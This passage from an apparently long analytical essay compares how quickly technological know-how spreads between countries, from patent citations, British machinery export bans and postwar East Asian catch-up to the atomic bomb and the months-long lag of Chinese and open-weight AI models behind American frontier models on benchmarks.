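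The first foreign citation can also come from any country, so the wait for it may shorten just because more countries now do research. Individual countries are slower to cite foreign work than the average suggests. American applicants cite American patents twice as fast as German or Chinese applicants do, and three times as fast as applicants in Japan or South Korea.

WIPO also tracked breakthroughs, which it identifies as patents with a combination of technical codes that no earlier patent had. For example, Harvard's 1985 patent on a mouse prone to cancer was the first to combine gene isolation with the injection of material into animals, and Seoul National University used the same combination for a diabetic mouse in 1996. Chinese inventors reused less than 5% of American breakthroughs within five years and 28% within 20, while Americans reused 70% of Chinese breakthroughs within five years.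 The 20-year figure covers only inventions from the early 2000s or before, when China did much less research, so it is a poor guide to how fast Chinese engineers learn today.

### Is a citation evidence of learning?

Patent citations are an imperfect record of learning, because an examiner may add a citation to work the inventor had never seen, and an inventor may, for strategic reasons, omit an earlier patent they learned from. In their 1992 working paper, Jaffe and colleagues accepted that many citations do not reflect learning, but argued that this made their test conservative. Random citations would blur any geographic pattern, so any pattern that still appears is probably stronger in reality.

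That is a reasonable defence of findings about where knowledge spreads, but not of findings about how fast. Online databases and automatic translation let examiners and patent lawyers find foreign patents sooner, and WIPO itself credits such tools for much of the faster diffusion. Some of the shorter wait may therefore reflect better searching rather than faster learning by engineers.

Patents also omit much of what a follower needs. Companies keep some methods secret, and tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together, does not appear in the documents. A citation shows at most that someone knew of an invention and had a related idea, not that they could have built the original. Published science takes even longer to reach patents, with papers receiving their first patent citation about ten years after publication, on average.

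### How much faster ideas travelled

The first foreign citation of the early 1970s came after 2.8 years, and the fastest tenth of Comin and Mestieri's adoption lags were eight years or less, which suggests that ideas spread about three times faster than the technologies themselves. Using the average adoption lag of 42 years instead raises the ratio to 15, but this compares the fastest foreign reader with the average country. Typical citations were slower than first foreign citations, with those to American patents of 1975 coming six and a half to eight years after the original, on average.

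Heavy use took much longer than either. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States had used a technology as much per person as another country did. In 1970, 32 of 112 countries had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year of the first Ford Model T. They were at least 62 years behind, although anyone could have studied a Model T decades earlier. Delays were shorter for newer technologies, and the United States did not always lead. In 2000, 28 of 145 countries used mobile phones more per person than the United States did.

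Ideas spread faster than they were put to productive use, probably at least three times as fast and often much faster. The ratio is least certain for the poorest countries, which appear in the technology statistics but produce few patents.

### Technologies missing from the record

The technology studies probably understate how slow diffusion was. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies from a database of 104, keeping those with good data from both rich and poor countries, which excluded any invention that failed or never reached poor countries. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Comin and Hobijn discarded a similar share and found that some of the implausible cases came from African countries that had gone through civil war or decolonisation, where new technology may have spread especially slowly.

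Lags for recent technologies may also look short partly because Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn, like Comin and Mestieri, date the internet's invention to 1983, so the data could not record a lag of more than 20 years for it. The average leaves out countries that had not adopted it by 2003. This cannot explain the whole trend, because lags were falling just as fast among technologies invented before 1950, which had much longer to spread.

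Unlike these technologies, AI might do research or take over an engineer's work. Such AI could help poor countries use technology more intensively if what they lack is skilled people, but much less if they lack electricity, roads or credit. The statistics measure the gap in intensity but not its causes, so they cannot show which of these shortages matters most.

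## Historical cases of countries that copied, overtook or fell behind

Countries have made very different use of the same technologies. Historical cases can suggest why, because they show how know-how reached a country and what the country did with it.

### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial know-how at home. An Act of 1718 penalised skilled workers who went abroad to practise their trades. Bans on exporting textile equipment began in 1695 and multiplied from 1774, when Britain feared the economic consequences of Richard Arkwright's spinning machines reaching America, according to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*. By 1786 the bans covered machines and tools for the cotton, steel and iron trades, and their parts, models and plans, according to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper. A captain who knowingly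 let prohibited tools on board had to pay £100.

The best-known leak of British spinning technology came through Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's methods. He sailed for America in 1789, having memorized the designs. Merchants in Rhode Island already had spinning machines modelled on Arkwright's but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them with the help of local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power, about 21 years after Arkwright patented his machine in 1769. It is hard to tell how much of this lag was due to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, since America also fought a war of independence in those years and had few skilled mechanics.

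Britain's emigration laws may even have helped to keep know-how abroad. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, a parliamentary committee reported in 1824 that many British artisans living overseas had stayed there because they wrongly believed they would face penalties if they returned. The committee called the laws "unjust and impolitic", and Parliament repealed them that year.

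Britain's ban on exporting machinery lasted until 1843. The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Exportation of Machinery* (1832), objected that it sacrificed the firms that made machines to the firms that used them. In an 1826 parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*), one speaker described manufacturers who could not fill foreign orders worth £20,000, and complained that skilled machine-makers were emigrating to build abroad what they could not export from Britain. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which helped run the policy, and concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

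Textile know-how spread much further than industrial prosperity did. Bombay's first cotton mill started production in the 1850s, almost 30 years before Japan's first large and profitable mill opened in Osaka in 1883. Mills in both cities bought their machines from Lancashire. But the economic historian Gregory Clark estimated in 1987 that one New England mill worker in 1910 did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan.

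Japan then pulled ahead. By 1929 the Japanese inventor Sakichi Toyoda had developed an automatic loom, and Platt Brothers, a leading Lancashire machine-maker, bought the rights to it. In the 1930s Japan overtook Britain as the largest exporter of cotton cloth. India had the older industry but remained poor. Japan had more schooling and governed itself, while India was under British rule and for decades had little tariff protection. Because the countries differed in all these ways at once, we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

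### Leading an industry or spreading a technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that economic leadership depends less on inventing a technology than on using it widely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner on the usual view, that great powers become dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading industries. Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and prompt further inventions in each of them. Electric cars are important but do not qualify, because they are useful only for transport.

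In an interview for EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding used factory electrification to illustrate why general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity. Factories that replaced their central steam engine with an electric one, but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine, gained little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own electric power and rearranged the floor. Ding thinks a country with many ordinary engineers can make such changes fastest, so its schools and training matter more than its most brilliant inventors.

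In the First Industrial Revolution, France also produced many of the major breakthroughs, but practical knowledge of mechanics was more common in Britain. Mechanics' institutes helped spread it through evening lectures. In a 2025 podcast from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, Ding said he was not trying to explain Britain's rise as a whole in his book, only how technology enabled it, if technology was the driving force.

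In the Second Industrial Revolution, which Ding dates from 1870 to 1913, Germany led in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain as the economic leader. It had trained more mechanical engineers, and much of its industry adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. The same kinds of machine tool could make parts for guns, sewing machines and bicycles, so an improvement for one industry helped the others. Germany's chemical discoveries did less to raise productivity across its economy.

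Japan was the challenger in the Third Industrial Revolution. In the 1980s its firms dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected its economy to overtake the American one. But computers spread more widely in the United States, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding attributes this partly to American universities, which could design their own software courses, while Japan's education ministry tried to control the curriculum centrally. The United States also attracted many foreign software engineers, whereas Japan restricted immigration.

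Ding infers that the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI. He told EIG that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at innovation than at spreading new technology through its economy. For example, it trailed the United States in the use of cloud computing and industrial software. In 2020–21, 159 American universities had at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. This measures how many institutions can teach AI, but not how many engineers they train. A few very large universities could train more than many small ones. Ding advises the United States to train more engineers and welcome foreign students instead of concentrating on stopping leaks to China.

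### Objections to Ding's theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews that raise several objections to Ding's theory, with a reply from Ding. Drezner argued that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replied that patents give an early indication. One method counts the technical fields whose patents use a technology's vocabulary. This count can show that a technology is widely applicable, but not which country will adopt it fastest.

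Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify what makes a training system effective, since otherwise we can identify a good system only by its success. Ding conceded that he had not done so. He wrote that training systems had changed in form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but still served to widen the pool of engineers.

David Kang questioned whether Japan's failure to overtake the United States needs a technological explanation. Japan had about half as many people, so even with equal productivity its economy would have been half the size. Kang also blamed Japan's reluctance to reform, which left it growing at only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding answered that Japan had been a serious challenger, because its income per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These two figures must use different prices, because half the population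 with 85% of the income per person would produce only about 43% of the output. The 71% probably reflects the strength of the yen at the time. Japan's smaller population therefore did limit the size of its economy, but it does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up.

American national security experts most often object to Ding's theory by saying that AI is different, because it may help to build better AI and so improve very suddenly. Ding told EIG that firms would still need people to deploy and monitor AI, and would have to reorganise, so AI would probably take decades to spread. He accepted that neither side was definitely right. His theory would be a poorer guide, though, if AI could do the work of ordinary engineers.

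Germany and Japan led important new industries without becoming the leading economy, so leading an industry is not enough to gain economic leadership. The evidence that engineers made the difference is weaker, because the United States also had a larger home market and more natural resources than Germany, and three industrial revolutions are too few to separate these causes. Ding tests the theory's account of computerisation on a larger group of countries, but most countries in such a sample were never contenders for economic leadership.

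### How East Asia caught up after 1945

Japan is one of history's most successful followers, though it may not have overtaken the United States. By Ding's figures, its productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it. If that took 40 years, Japan's productivity grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than America's.

Much of the know-how came from abroad under contract. In the early 1950s the company that became Sony licensed the transistor from the American firm Western Electric, and by 1955 it was selling transistor radios. South Korea built its first large modern steelworks, which opened in 1973, with Japanese money and engineering help. Hyundai's first car of its own, the Pony of 1975, had an Italian body design and a Japanese engine. In 1976 a Taiwanese government institute licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers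 to the United States to learn to use it. That programme laid the groundwork for TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker.

A firm that licensed a technology still needed the workforce, suppliers and management to use it well. Toyota's managers studied Ford's factories but could not simply copy them, because the Japanese car market was too small for long runs of a single model. They developed ways to make several models on the same line with little stock. South Korea and Taiwan expanded schooling and trained many engineers, and their governments directed credit and other support to industries they wanted to develop.

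Exports made with cheap labour helped pay for all this. In the 1960s South Korea sold clothing, plywood and wigs. Its factories were less productive than American ones, but wages were so much lower that their goods were still cheaper. The earnings paid for foreign machinery, and foreign buyers demanded higher quality than customers at home might have. As wages rose, firms moved into ships, cars and electronics, by which time their workers and managers had more experience.

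Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from learning. In 1994 Paul Krugman argued that East Asia had grown mainly by adding workers, schooling and machinery, with little gain in efficiency. Kang, in the reviews of Ding's book, contrasts this with Ding's figure that greater efficiency accounted for 78% of China's growth from 1978 to 2007. The two sources of growth are hard to separate, because a new machine adds to a country's capital and also contains foreign know-how. Either way, East Asian countries needed decades of heavy investment as well as know-how.

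Automation could prevent later followers from taking this route. If robots in rich countries could sew clothes and assemble phones more cheaply than people anywhere, low wages would no longer attract orders. A poor country would then lose export earnings and factory experience, even if it could download the best AI models.

### Copying the atomic bomb

The basic physics of the atomic bomb became public almost at once, when the American government published the Smyth Report in 1945. The report described the principle of one bomb design and the processes for making its nuclear material. But the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building a bomb also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that such documents leave out. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons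 laboratories and studied how other countries had built their bombs.

Even leading physicists underestimated the practical work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs, because he thought the job would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans, in 1942, provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to a later version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

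The next four countries to build a bomb all took longer than the United States.

| Country | What it could learn from earlier programmes | Approximate time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing, as it was first | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description of an American bomb | 4 years |
| Britain | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years |
| France | No known design to copy | 6 years |
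| China | Soviet training and equipment, but no full design | 9 years |

The Soviets got their description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, said the description hardly reduced the amount of experimental work. His team still had to learn how to cast large explosive charges without flaws and detonate them all at once. Khariton first asked for 70 people for his laboratory but eventually needed many times that number.

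Britain had Fuchs himself and other Los Alamos veterans, but they knew only parts of the process. None of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese bomb design and still took several years to master the explosive system.

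Besides the difficulty of copying, these durations reflect the vast industrial task of producing plutonium or enriched uranium, which each country had to do for itself. Some countries also had less money or urgency than the United States did during the war. MacKenzie therefore warns against using the durations to estimate how long it takes to design a bomb. They still show that a follower with excellent information can take longer than the original inventor. If an economy doubled every year, a four-year lag would mean a 16-fold gap in output.

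Followers did have the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The Soviet Union, for example, could concentrate on plutonium first because it knew that a plutonium bomb had worked. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than it had, perhaps because by then they had experienced designers of their own.

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, when it was still one of the world's poorest countries. The programme employed several hundred thousand people, including peasants with basic training in uranium prospecting. So a government can master a very difficult technology by concentrating its resources on it, without transforming the rest of the economy.

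Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) that a lack of tacit knowledge usually delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but rarely stops it. Equipment can also eventually replace skill, according to Dennis. At first, only unusually gifted technicians could successfully perform the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. Iraq tried to use equipment in place of skill when it sought a nuclear bomb in the 1980s. It bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software from abroad, but by 1991 it still had no finished design, largely because it lacked people with the right skills.

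## How far follower countries' AI models lag behind the leader's

Tests by outside groups put the best Chinese AI models months behind the best American ones, whereas countries took years to copy the atomic bomb. Estimates for 2026 range from under two months to about ten, depending on what the tests cover and how the analyst calculates the lag. The data on AI are much fuller than the handful of dates available for nuclear programmes, because developers release new models every few weeks and these groups run many of the same tests on them.

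### Reading a lag off a capability scale

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them. For the ECI, Epoch AI therefore fits one statistical model to the results of many benchmarks. It gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score is

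score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Since all the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch AI can compare models that took partly different tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

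The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. The best American models had scored about 150 since GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and they passed 151.6 on 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if the lag is counted from Gemini 3 Pro, or more than eight if it is counted from GPT-5, which Kimi only just beat. Drawing a straight line between the two American models' scores gives a lag of a little under seven months.

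All three figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. This backward-looking lag is the *L* in the formula for the output gap. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It equals the backward-looking lag on the day the follower reaches that level, so today's two lags differ if the backward-looking lag has changed by then.

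In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated the backward-looking and forward-looking lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 had a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier on the backward-looking measure. But in April Anthropic had given selected organisations access to a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161. If the trend in Chinese models continued, they would reach that score in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Unlike the backward-looking lag, which is an uncertain measurement, the forward-looking lag is a projection from a trend that may not last.

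### Chinese models and open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and counted the time since the best American model was last no more than one point ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

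Many other estimates compare open-weight models, which any country can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The open-weight lag measures how far behind the best downloadable models are, while the Chinese lag measures how far behind the models that one follower country can build are. The open-weight lag matters more to a country with no frontier developers of its own.

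In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been 3.5 months behind closed ones since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Because Meta is an American company, Llama shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. This does not explain the whole difference between the 3.5-month and seven-month estimates, which also use different rules for when one model has caught up with another.

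Since then, comparing Chinese models with American ones has become more like comparing open-weight models with closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. American companies still release open-weight models, but these trail the Chinese ones. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

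Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. Because ECI scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as matching an earlier closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months.

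Even six months may understate the lag. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 ECI points over the same period, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. The calculated lag is shorter because the frontier rises in jumps, and Epoch AI counts from the last day before the leader jumped ahead of the follower's level. For Kimi K2.6, it counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of five months instead of eight.

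The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute also tracks the lag in cyber capabilities, because it is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a capable hacking model without the same safeguards. The institute estimated that this lag had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

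### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

The choice of tests can affect the estimated lag more than the choice of rule. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it was about as capable as American models from two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found V4 Pro similar in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

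CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subjects, which it chose before seeing the results. Two had non-public questions. Like Epoch AI, it fitted a statistical model, but to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In this model, an AI with capability θ has odds of e^(θ − δ) of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI then rescaled capability so that every 200 points triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

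The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varies widely by subject, which the overall score does not show. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics competition, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96%. It was much further behind on the two tests with hidden questions, which covered translating software into another programming language (44% to 78%) and abstract visual puzzles (46% to 79%). But it was also far behind on a set of hacking challenges without hidden questions (32% to 71%), so hidden questions alone do not explain the larger gaps. Giving more weight to mathematics and science would shorten the estimated lag.

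The contrast is similar on the Intelligence Index, a popular combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, according to scaling01, who considers it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

| Model | Basis of the estimate | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | about 2 months |
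| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The second figure comes from the online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and both figures for Kimi K3 are scaling01's.

One reason for such differences is that developers can tune a model to a benchmark. If the questions are public, they may end up in the training data, or a developer may train the model on many similar tasks. The score then rises more than the model's general ability does. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this effect is large. The analysts set target scores for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each target and the first open-weight model doing so. Open-weight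 models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The results were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone, except that those models were further behind before July 2024.

Private benchmarks have their own biases, which may make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, a set of difficult mathematics problems. To guard against set-up errors, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's reported results. It still found a lag of eight months, so the true lag in spring 2026 was probably closer to eight months than to four.

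If output doubled every month, a four-month lag would mean a 16-fold output gap and an eight-month lag a 256-fold one.

### Gaps in per cent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in scores rather than a length of time. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the gap was around 3% by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

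We can't convert these percentage gaps into months unless we know how fast the leader's score is rising. The gaps also shrink as both models approach full marks, so they can reach a record low without any change in the time lag. In graduate-level science, GPT-5.5 got 4% of the questions wrong and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 10%. The gap was only six percentage points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes.

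### Is the lag getting shorter?

The best case for a shrinking lag comes from Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divided the history of language models into three eras, tested each era's models on benchmarks from that period, and measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model.

The first era began with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models matched it in July 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI opened it to developers. The second era began with o1-preview, which worked through problems step by step before answering. DeepSeek matched it in 8.5 months with an updated version of R1. Cloutier and colleagues date the third era, of AI agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. The catch-up time roughly halved with each new era.

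Three eras are very few to infer a trend from, and the last figure depends on which model counts as the first. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. An open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, much more than half of 8.5 months.

The leaders were also releasing models faster. The average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives lags of 2.4 releases in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. So the followers caught up in fewer months but were no closer in number of releases. Each release may now be a smaller improvement, but a shorter lag still doesn't necessarily narrow the output gap if the leader has also sped up.

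By contrast, the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since then on both public and private tests. Both results can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues track how soon followers match one early model in each era, while the other analysis tracks many levels of performance.

Extrapolating these trends has already produced one failed forecast. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin was cautious about this result, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks from the same firm, the average lag held steady at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still three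 months behind by Raschka's count.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) contains figures that can be extrapolated in a similar way. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open models, used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models by how long their tasks would take a person. It estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task that closed models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every 5.5 months. By the formula used for the output gap, a 4.4-month lag therefore meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. For open-weight models the doubling time was 3.9 months. At those rates they would overtake closed models in about 11 months, but both trends would have to hold for nearly a year, and Dborin's trend did not hold for six months.

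The gap between open and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has changed by only a few points. It averaged 7 points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, and Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September. A single release can cause a change of that size, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A week later, Raschka found a lag of three months. The two figures are compatible because Ahmed gave an upper limit on what may happen, while Raschka measured where the best open-weight model stood at the time. A nine-month lag would also be only slightly longer than the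 eight months CAISI had found in the spring.

### A handful of models

An average lag calculated over hundreds of days can rest on only a few model releases, because the best Chinese model changes only a few times a year. A single release can therefore change the apparent lag. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, the widest gap in the chart of open-weight models. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Analysts could have reached opposite conclusions about whether China was keeping up, depending on whether they wrote in late December or late January.

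The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores can also change after a model's release as Epoch AI adds new results. Its estimate for o3 rose from 144 in its October 2025 data to 147 in its May 2026 data. At the frontier's recent pace, three points is about three months of progress.

Benchmark scores are also weak evidence of how a model performs in daily work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they preferred to work with Fable 5, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

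Efficiency also matters, because a country with limited compute can run fewer copies of an inefficient model. scaling01 argues that Chinese models use more computation to reach the same answer, so the ECI understates how far behind they are. However, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Both can be true, because developers' prices need not reflect how much computation a model uses.

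### Late and unreleased models

All these lags compare release dates, but a developer knows how to build a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A Chinese model passed it 14 months after that release, or about 21 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4. To estimate the lag in know-how, we would have to subtract from those 21 months the time the Chinese developer spent preparing its own model for release.

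The lag in know-how is the lag between releases, plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. The delays cancel out if both developers wait equally long, but American developers probably wait longer because they do more safety testing. scaling01 thinks this could add about a month. Cloutier and colleagues point out that long delays are not new. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, about 114 days later. That is half as long as OpenAI held back GPT-4. Such delays therefore lengthen the true lag but do not explain why it appears to have shrunk.

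Unreleased models are harder to account for. They don't affect a backward-looking lag if they are far above the follower's level. Kimi K3, for example, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind whether or not scaling01 counted Mythos Preview. But such models increase the distance the follower still has to cover. Developers can also use them in their own research, so the leader may already benefit from capabilities that do not appear in any public comparison.

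The lag in research know-how should be measured from when the leader can first build a model, and the lag in economic transformation from when firms can first use it. A leader that keeps its best models in the laboratory therefore has a longer lead in research than in production.

### Research papers as an earlier measure

Before there were frontier models to benchmark, researchers tried to measure know-how itself, rather than its products, by counting and comparing scientific papers. The most direct attempt, *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), used two large databases of computer science papers and sorted the papers by the countries where their authors worked. It then compared the topics that Chinese and American researchers were studying, to see how long China took to follow American trends.

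Researchers found that China's lag in research topics had disappeared by 2018. They credit open access to papers and algorithms, Chinese researchers abroad and those who had returned, and weak data protection, which gave developers more data to train on.

China published more AI papers than the United States but still lagged on measures of their quality. One such measure in the study divides the number of papers a country has in the most cited 20% by the number expected from its total output. In the study's example, a country that publishes 80,000 papers would be expected to have 16,000 in the top fifth, so if it has only 8,000, its score is 0.5.

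Cady and Etzioni, in *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, used papers published through 2018 to forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most cited 1% of papers by 2025. A 2021 forecast that Min and colleagues cite brought this forward to 2023. Citations take years to build up, so such measures may understate the quality of a country's recent research.

Comparing the topics of papers shows whether researchers know what to work on, but not whether they can make it work at scale. By this measure, China had caught up in 2018, yet Chinese developers took 14 months to match GPT-4 after its release in 2023. Papers, like patents, also leave out company secrets and tacit knowledge.

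## Case studies of how AI know-how reaches other developers

OpenAI has never published how it built GPT-4 or its first reasoning model, o1, yet Chinese developers matched both. Papers and downloadable models gave them some of the know-how. They could infer more from product announcements, hire people who had done similar work, or train their own models on answers from leading models.

### Papers and open weights

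The basic design of today's language models is public. Google researchers described it in 2017, and in 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. Leading developers have since become more secretive. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method.

Outsiders can see an open-weight model's exact architecture and train the finished model further, but they cannot see the training data or the experiments that failed. DeepSeek has been unusually open, publishing its methods as well as its weights.

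Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the big developers still follow the academic literature and can copy open models as easily as anyone else. Publication therefore helps them stay ahead as well as helping followers keep up.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. It won an international prediction contest by a wide margin in late 2020, but DeepMind did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team led by David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a similar system, RoseTTAFold.

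The team had only an outline to work from. It knew that AlphaFold 2 compared a protein with related sequences using attention, a technique that lets a network weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others. It also knew that a single network turned the sequences into a structure, and that rotating the protein rotated the prediction in the same way. The team had to work out for itself the detailed architecture, the training tricks and the loss functions, which define the errors that a network learns to reduce.

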